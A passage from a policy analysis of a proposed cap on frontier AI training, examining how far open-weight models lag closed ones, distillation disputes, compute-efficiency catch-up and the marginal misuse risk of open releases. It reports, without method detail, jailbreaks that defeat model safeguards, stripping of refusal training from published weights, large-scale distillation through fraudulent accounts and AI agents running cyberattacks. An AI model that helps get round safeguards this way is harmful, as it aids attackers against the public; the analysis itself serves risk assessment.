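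Gomes most fears that developers will move to downloading models and running them on private machines, but OpenRouter's data does not cover that use. A developer who sends requests to GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter is still using a commercial service that keeps records of the traffic. A rise in open-weight traffic on OpenRouter is therefore not itself a rise in unsupervised use, which could grow even if that traffic stayed flat.

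Gomes's evidence does not settle the question either. The Gartner survey on employees' use of prohibited AI tools has no data from before the bans, so it cannot show whether a ban increased or reduced that use. Also, an employee who uses a public chatbot against company policy escapes only the employer's supervision, because the chatbot's provider can still refuse a request or close the account.

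Gomes also mentions that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Unsupervised use is now easy enough that many people could move to it. But people also choose these tools because they are cheap and private, so their growth is not evidence that restrictions drove anyone to them. The smuggling of Nvidia chips is a direct response to a restriction, but it involves hardware buyers, not people who lost access to a model.

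A proper test would follow the same users before and after they lost access and compare them with similar users who kept it. The June order could have allowed this comparison if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, no users kept access for comparison.

### How a treaty bar would differ

The chip controls took resources away from Chinese companies, whereas the bar would leave an excluded firm with chips, money and staff that it could no longer use for frontier training. The Chinese case therefore provides little evidence about where those resources would go. It does show that developers can produce widely used open-weight models with far less hardware than the leading American companies have. An excluded firm would start with more hardware than the Chinese developers had, so under a high training cap it could probably do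 at least as well.

The Chinese experience probably overstates how readily excluded firms would publish, in two respects. The controls limited serving as well as training, which gave some Chinese companies a reason to publish. An excluded firm with spare chips would not have that reason. An excluded firm would also have more revenue to protect, since the large American developers sell access worldwide, while Chinese companies were trying to win foreign customers who distrusted them.

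Chinese companies could also keep trying to catch up. The controls made large training runs harder for them but did not forbid any, and open releases helped them attract talent and investment for the next model. The bar would forbid the largest runs. A firm that had given up hope of leading might care less about a reputation for strong models, or it might decide that its researchers were now best used competing in open-weight models.

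Governments would also play a different role. Beijing was not a party to the American controls. It helped its companies with cheap electricity and subsidies, and until 2026 it gave little sign of wanting to limit what they published. Under a treaty bar, an excluded firm's own government would enforce the restriction and could attach conditions to publication. A Chinese company outside the agreement, or one whose government enforced it loosely, would be closer to the position Chinese companies are in now. Chinese developers also had strong American models to learn from, including through distillation, and a secretive joint project would give excluded firms much less to learn from.

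American rules on AI models have so far tended to be less strict for models with published weights. According to Cheung and Wang, a rule the US government issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but not those of published ones. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect. The administration's framework for examining models before release applies only to closed models, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy institute in Washington. Such rules can directly encourage publication, because a company can avoid them by publishing its weights. A training cap would give no such advantage, because a run above the cap would be illegal whether or not the developer later published the weights.

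Another difference is that the June order removed finished models from sale but left Anthropic free to train new ones, while the three proposals would restrict training and let companies go on selling the models they have. Customers would lose nothing on the day the bar took effect. They would notice it only when the better models they expected did not arrive, and they would have months or years to compare alternatives.

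Anthropic also had no reason to change its business. It called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon, which it did in less than three weeks. A company barred for many years would have to reconsider what it trained and how it earned money. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence about whether a bar would shift researchers and chips to open-weight work. At most, it shows how customers might switch to existing open-weight developers and bring them new money, but the data are too poor to estimate the size of that effect.

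## What open-weight models could do under a training cap

In the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about two to seven months, depending on the test. A cap could lengthen this lag, because it would limit the size of training runs and leave open-weight developers with less frontier work to copy. Meanwhile, better training methods would keep improving the models that a run of any permitted size could produce.

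### The lag in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the lag in detail in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The first test had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

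The second test used simulated computer networks. In one, attacking a company with about 20 machines takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025, though V4-Pro's result on this network suggests a longer lag.

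The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

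AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune them for the tests. The study used only a few simulated networks, and these had no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. It covers only hacking and does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

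Other measurements are broadly similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, a lag of six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. Because the tests differ, this does not show that the gap widened after July, but it gives no sign that the gap kept narrowing.

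The lag is shorter on general ability. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first public sale of a closed model with a given score and the release of the weights of a model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, 71 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

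The lag behind closed models grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it had reached 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October the model scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind the best closed model's 58. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). To tell whether a bar on frontier training had changed the lag, researchers would therefore have to compare averages over several releases.

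The headline figures may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

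### What open-weight developers take from the frontier

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that can buy access to a model can distil it too.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay so close to them. Original ideas are an unlikely explanation, since the leaders have at least as many good researchers and can run more experiments. Copying published methods helps, but the leaders can copy them too. Distillation is the most convincing explanation because it mainly helps developers who are behind.

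Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, needs little data. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, whereas a large model's main training run uses trillions. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition test, close to R1's 79.8. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so a small model cannot learn everything the larger one can do.

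Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach the same broad range of abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Savings can be much larger for a single skill, such as mathematics. Developers still need other training, because a model usually learns to reason well across many tasks through large-scale trial and error.

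Published methods also save time. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies built similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Just learning that a method works can lead competitors to try it, though they still have to work out the details and then train a new model, which might take three months.

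### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot by matching data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot's questions were mostly about coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. Later, Moonshot tried to reconstruct the reasoning Claude goes through before it answers.

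The July accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was about a newer pair of models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he alleged large-scale distillation. Kratsios published no proof. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of proof, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

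Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a leading model. In *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the blogger ignacyr still finds it plausible that K3 learned from Claude, partly because people who gave several models the same prompts got similar answers.

Moonshot's reply is a good argument against the idea that it built K3 from scratch on Fable's output. Moonshot had even less than 37 days to use Fable 5, since Anthropic had switched the model off for almost three weeks of that period. But a developer can add distilled data near the end of training, and needs little of it. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which had been on sale for much longer. Distillation is also compatible with real innovation, because Moonshot's engineers can design a new architecture and still take some of the training data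 from Claude. No public evidence shows how much of K3's ability came from Anthropic, so Epoch AI's general estimate of a several-fold saving is the best guide.

Chinese developers released no flagship models between late July and late October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. The later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence against that conclusion, although 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, treats it as proof that the observers were wrong. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), so the new model would have kept anything K3 had learned from Claude. The gap in releases is also weak evidence that Chinese progress depended on copying, because three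 months between flagship models is not a long time.

### If the joint project kept its models secret

A project that published nothing and sold no access would cut off frontier spillover only gradually. Developers could still use every published method and distil the closed models that were on sale when the bar began, but they would have no better models to learn from. Because distillation cannot take a model much beyond the one it copies, open-weight models would approach the level of the best models from before the bar, and further progress would depend on their developers' own ideas.

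How much a developer would lose without distillation depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient anyway. Suppose distillation cuts the computation a developer needs to a third. Losing it would then set the developer back a year if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about six months if it improves tenfold.

Excluded firms would be in a better position than Moonshot. OpenAI, for example, could distil its own strongest model with no limits on use and full access to the model's reasoning. Generating the data counts as running a model, so only the smaller training run would fall under the cap unless the treaty also covered data generation. This is one way displaced effort could produce better open-weight models than today's developers can. However, Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same broad range of abilities.

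If MacAskill's project sold access to its models, some of the spillover would remain. Some customers might collect the models' answers for training, as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts did despite Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions. The project could reduce this by selling access only to weaker models or only to customers it had checked.

Secrecy would also make the lag hard to measure. All the estimates above compare open-weight models with closed ones that outsiders can test. If the project hid its models and the excluded firms' closed models improved slowly, the measured lag could fall to zero while the project moved further ahead.

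### Existing models and the two caps

The table compares some existing models with the proposed caps of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and its capability index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points on the index.

| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
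| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Training computation is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different developers and years. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so the comparison exaggerates normal progress.

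DeepSeek's two models are the closest thing in the table to a test of a cap. Between May and December 2025, the company's best score rose by 4 points while its training computation hardly changed. This suggests that open-weight models would keep improving under a fixed cap, although the margins of error overlap and DeepSeek could learn from newer frontier models during those months.

The best open-weight models have since grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 问舟, whereas R1 uses 37 billion. Training computation rises in proportion to the number of parameters used per token and to the amount of data. Training a model of K3.1 Pro's size on as much data as R1 would therefore take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 11 times the lower cap and about a ninetieth of the higher one. This is a rough estimate, and Moonshot may have used more data.

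### How long a capped run would take to catch up

Under a fixed cap, a new model can match an older one trained with more compute once training has become efficient enough. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the wait is log(R)/log(g) years, where R is the ratio of the larger run's compute to the smaller's. With g = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match today's runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, and runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of R1's, after about 15 months.

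The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers the years 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Some newer estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study of open models that found about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four to eight times a year from two families of Meta's Llama models, with margins of error from one to ten.

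MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much faster progress. For each of several levels of ability, it identifies the smallest training run that had reached that level by each date, then measures how quickly that size fell between 2023 and 2025. The typical fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across the levels was about 60-fold. Unlike the older figure, these include gains from post-training and distillation. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

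The data behind this are thin. For individual levels of ability, the annual improvement ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that newer models may score well partly because developers prepare them for the tests. Yet even a critic of the method forecast that by September 2026, matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, down from the 3.8 × 10^24 used to train it, a 13-fold improvement in a year.

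Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of that gain to better training data, including data that other models generate.

A slower estimate rests on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most changes saved less than half of the computation, and all the tested changes together saved less than 90 percent. The larger gains came from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from balancing model size and data better. The benefits of both grow with the size of the run. Epoch AI uses these results to estimate algorithmic progress at 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. That figure is probably too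 low for current models, because the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and left out improvements in data and post-training.

The table shows how many months a run of 10^24 FLOP would need to match three larger models at each rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (about 1.1 × 10^25) | GPT-5 (perhaps 6.6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 21 | 36 | 63 |
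| 3-fold | 15 | 26 | 46 |
| 10-fold | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| 20-fold | 6 | 10 | 17 |

The faster rates are more relevant to a developer trying to match an existing model, because they measure this kind of catching up. Threefold now looks like a cautious estimate rather than a central one, and tenfold is a better guess for the first year or two of a bar. Progress would probably slow after that, as developers used up what they could learn from the old frontier models.

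All these waits are for a developer that starts from scratch. It could instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further, as Zhipu did with its own earlier model. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", according to a Zhipu announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If a cap of 10^24 FLOP counted only new computation, a developer could use all of it to improve a model whose earlier training had already exceeded the cap. The MIRI draft limits such further training to 10^23 FLOP, which would leave some room for improvement, but less than the full cap would.

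### More researchers and smaller experiments

Displaced researchers could speed up these gains, but the loss of frontier-scale experiments could slow them. If the extra staff doubled the pace, efficiency would improve threefold every six months, and the 15-month wait to match R1 would fall to seven and a half months. If the loss of large experiments halved the pace instead, the wait would be 30 months. If both happened, the wait would stay at 15 months.

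Doubling the number of researchers would probably not double the pace, because many would work on the same ideas. But a low cap would make their experiments unusually cheap. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.9 million, so an excluded firm with $1 billion could afford about 500 full-size trials. It could test each idea at the size it meant to use, while a frontier company has to test ideas on small models and hope that they still work in a run that costs hundreds of times more.

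Efficiency gains might slow under a cap because big improvements have tended to need big experiments. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that developers needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm the most important ones. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that much of what looks like steady invention may come from the growth of training runs, because some methods help more as runs get larger. A fixed cap would end that growth, so if they are right, even many displaced researchers might not keep efficiency improving at its past rate.

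These findings mostly concern model design. Better data and post-training explain much of the recent progress. GLM-5.3's developer, for example, improved a model without a new large pre-training run. A low cap would therefore probably slow open-weight progress without stopping it, and displaced researchers would be most useful in data and post-training.

### Room under the higher cap

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would hardly restrict open-weight developers at first. Even without new methods, a company that could pay for the run could use about 90 times as much computation as the rough estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lack of money and chips limits these developers now, so resources displaced from frontier training could improve open-weight models much more than they could under the lower cap.

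Once open-weight developers reached the higher cap, their lag behind the project would depend on how fast the project's training runs grew. Suppose both start at 10^27 FLOP, efficiency improves threefold a year for both, and the project's runs grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs have since 2020. After a year, the best permitted run has three times its initial effective compute, and the project's has 15 times. The project reached three times after about five months, so the lag is about seven months, and it grows by another seven each year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, the lag grows by about five months a year. It would grow faster if the project kept its best methods secret.

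MAGIC's own models would start at about GPT-4's level, so published models would at first be more capable. To keep the capability of new models trained from scratch constant, MAGIC would have to lower its cap by two-thirds every year if efficiency improves threefold annually, or by nine-tenths if it improves tenfold.

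## How much misuse further open releases would add

A more capable open-weight model adds harm only if it makes new kinds of attack possible or existing kinds easier. Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and human skill already allow. If a fraudster uses a new model to write a letter that an older model could have written just as well, the harm from that letter does not count toward the new model's marginal risk. In the break-even formula, m is the marginal risk per unit of displaced work.

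For one type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and by the average damage of a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with the tools they have, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. A new model that raises the success rate to 3 percent adds $5 million. A second model that leaves the success rate at 2 percent but makes attacks so much cheaper that criminals try twice as often adds $10 million. Tests of ability measure something close to the success rate, so they would miss the harm the second model adds.

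### Controls that end with publication

Monitoring, filters, bans and withdrawal all require control over access, as AISI points out, so developers can't apply them to copies on other people's machines. People who have the weights can also often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Releasing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to correct mistakes. In Grok 4.5, made by xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Both models are closed, so their developers can fix the weakness for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but attackers can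 keep using the old one.

Far.ai's finding also implies that publishing a model's weights adds less risk than it would if closed models were secure, because an attacker who can get help from a closed model already has part of what an open-weight model offers.

Some published models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but government testers found similar weakness in another Chinese model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks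 in tests.

A published model also becomes part of the baseline, so releasing another of the same strength adds less risk. The harm a model does through hacking may fade over time, because software companies can fix the flaws that the model finds.

### Cyberattacks since September 2026

The best evidence on real attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three NCSC staff, describes reports from organisations in several sectors of attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs with which a language model can carry out an attack largely by itself. Security professionals originally built such programs for authorised mock attacks. The agency attributed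 the attackers' speed, scale and low costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's servers.

The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel, because the attackers exploited old weaknesses and their AI agents used hacking tools no better than those a typical attacker already had. The gain came from automation. Compared with people working without them, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run on a large scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale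 and efficiency without changing their goals much.

In this account, attackers make more attempts, and a larger share may succeed, since an automated search can find a forgotten password or key within minutes. That is marginal harm even though no single step is new. It is unclear how much of this harm comes from open weights, because the agency mentions open models and resold access together without saying how often attackers used each. If no open models existed, some of these attackers would buy resold access instead. They would probably pay more, and the developer might notice them and close the account.

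The size of the rise is also uncertain. Three weeks before the blog post, British officials said that software companies were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if the new attacks mostly used old flaws, or if the agency received reports of them late. Neither article gives a count of incidents.

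Evidence about individual models is thinner still. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Later that month came a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure is a report of a flaw, often made so that others can fix it, rather than an attack, and it does not show whether the finder used an open model.

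The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety. An attacker who runs downloaded weights on a private machine leaves no record with the developer, and a victim usually sees the intrusion but not which model the attacker used. Anthropic can search its logs for misuse of Claude, but Zhipu has no logs for copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

### What tests add to the record

Tests show more clearly that recent releases gave attackers new abilities. UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model in June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The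 best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, completing an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for these comparisons. The results therefore show how far open models trail in ability, but overstate the help an ordinary customer could get from the closed ones.

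GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done in April. Blanco reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of this ability, so GLM-5.3 made it newly available to most attackers.

### Biology

The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as hacking and found that it trailed two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which require knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish that part of its test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that "the frontier of capability is not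 the frontier of risk". A weaker model that always helps can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

This comparison is between models, but marginal risk also depends on what a person could do with textbooks, scientific papers and a search engine. To measure it directly, researchers would give two groups of beginners the same practical task, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. Even with good answers from a model, a person would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make a working weapon. SaferAI's result is a reason for concern about what open-weight models will answer, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 made a biological attack more likely.

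Records of past harm cannot show how much misuse further releases would add, because the feared attacks are so rare. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, adding 2,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of a decade without such an attack would fall only from 99.0 to 98.8 percent, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the release was harmless. Estimates of m for biology therefore rest mainly on tests and expert judgement, and people who trust different tests will choose very different values.

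### A tenth model of equal strength

An attacker needs only one model and can choose the best one available, so a new release adds to the attacker's ability only by the amount it exceeds that model. If nine equally capable models are already free to download, a tenth adds little. The displacement argument assumes that more releases mean more harm, but the number of releases is a poor way to estimate misuse, because nearly all the added risk comes from the few that are more capable than any model already available. An excluded firm would be unlikely to release such a model at first under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but could do so under a cap of 10^27.

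Even a record-setting open release may only bring harm forward. If an excluded firm publishes in March what another developer would have published in July, it adds four months of misuse but makes little difference after that. Defenders also lose four months in which they could have found and fixed weaknesses before the ability became freely available.

A new open model that only matches those already released might still add harm, partly because models with the same score can fail on different tasks. If two models each solve 80 percent of tasks and their failures are unrelated, an attacker with both can solve 96 percent, but still only 80 percent if both fail on the same tasks. Models trained on similar data probably share many weaknesses, so the real gain should lie in between and shrink with each further model.

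Price is another reason. At the prices AISI reported, $1,000 would buy about 12 full runs on the simulated company network with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model succeeded in 1 percent of runs, an attacker could expect about eight successes in 840. A real network would have alarms, which hundreds of clumsy attempts might set off. Still, a release can add harm by being cheaper than earlier models of the same ability, as in the example where criminals doubled their attempts.

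Size has a similar effect. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent servers to run it, and the company that owns the servers might notice an attack. An equally capable model that fits on a personal computer could be used without those servers. A training cap could encourage such models, because firms that cannot use more computation would look for ways to get more ability from less. Users also adapt open models to particular tasks, and a wider choice of models gives them more to start from. Defenders benefit from this too. Cisco has released open-weight models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities in code.

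More publishers also make it more likely that at least one will be careless. Suppose each of ten firms has an independent 90 percent chance of removing dangerous abilities before it publishes a record-setting model. The chance that all ten do so is about 35 percent, and attackers need only one model that still has them. Firms rushing to replace lost frontier revenue might cut their safety work. Zhipu, a leading developer, released GLM-5.2, a strong model, without publishing a safety framework. But some excluded firms would have larger and more experienced safety teams than today's open-weight developers, so their releases could instead be safer.

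### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the published model would not extend what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

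| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The rest probably came from general programming skill. The model's training beyond K3 covered hundreds of areas of use, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and it scores close to the best closed models on coding. A model that can read complex code and correct its own errors has much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw, even if its training included few examples of attacks. A developer could remove more of this ability by making the model worse at programming, but few customers would want such a model.

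The cuts look more successful when K3.1 Pro is compared with the best of these open models already available, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have raised the highest score among them by 4.8 points, while the released version left it unchanged. On this measure, the cuts reduced the marginal risk of the release to zero, even though the released model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor.

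The method works only as long as other developers show similar restraint. If every firm stays just below the best published model, attackers gain nothing new. Once one firm exceeds that level, the others can match it without adding much risk, so the limit rises for everyone. Users can also train a published model further and may restore some of what Moonshot left out.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make more open-weight models because careful publishers can make them safer. American laboratories have more computing capacity and safety researchers, and could develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities and build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.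 Otherwise, Hedlin argues, less safe Chinese models will spread around the world.

If Hedlin is right, a bar that pushed American firms into open weights could have some safety benefits. But a safer model helps most with ordinary users, who might choose it over a Chinese one, while attackers can still download the more dangerous model. Safer American releases would reduce what attackers can do only if other developers adopted the same methods, or stopped publishing because they had lost their customers. Hedlin expects new releases to spread safeguards to other countries, and thinks that having comparable models would help the United States and China agree on common standards.

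### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a dispute over whether the United States should restrict open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and fix problems in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

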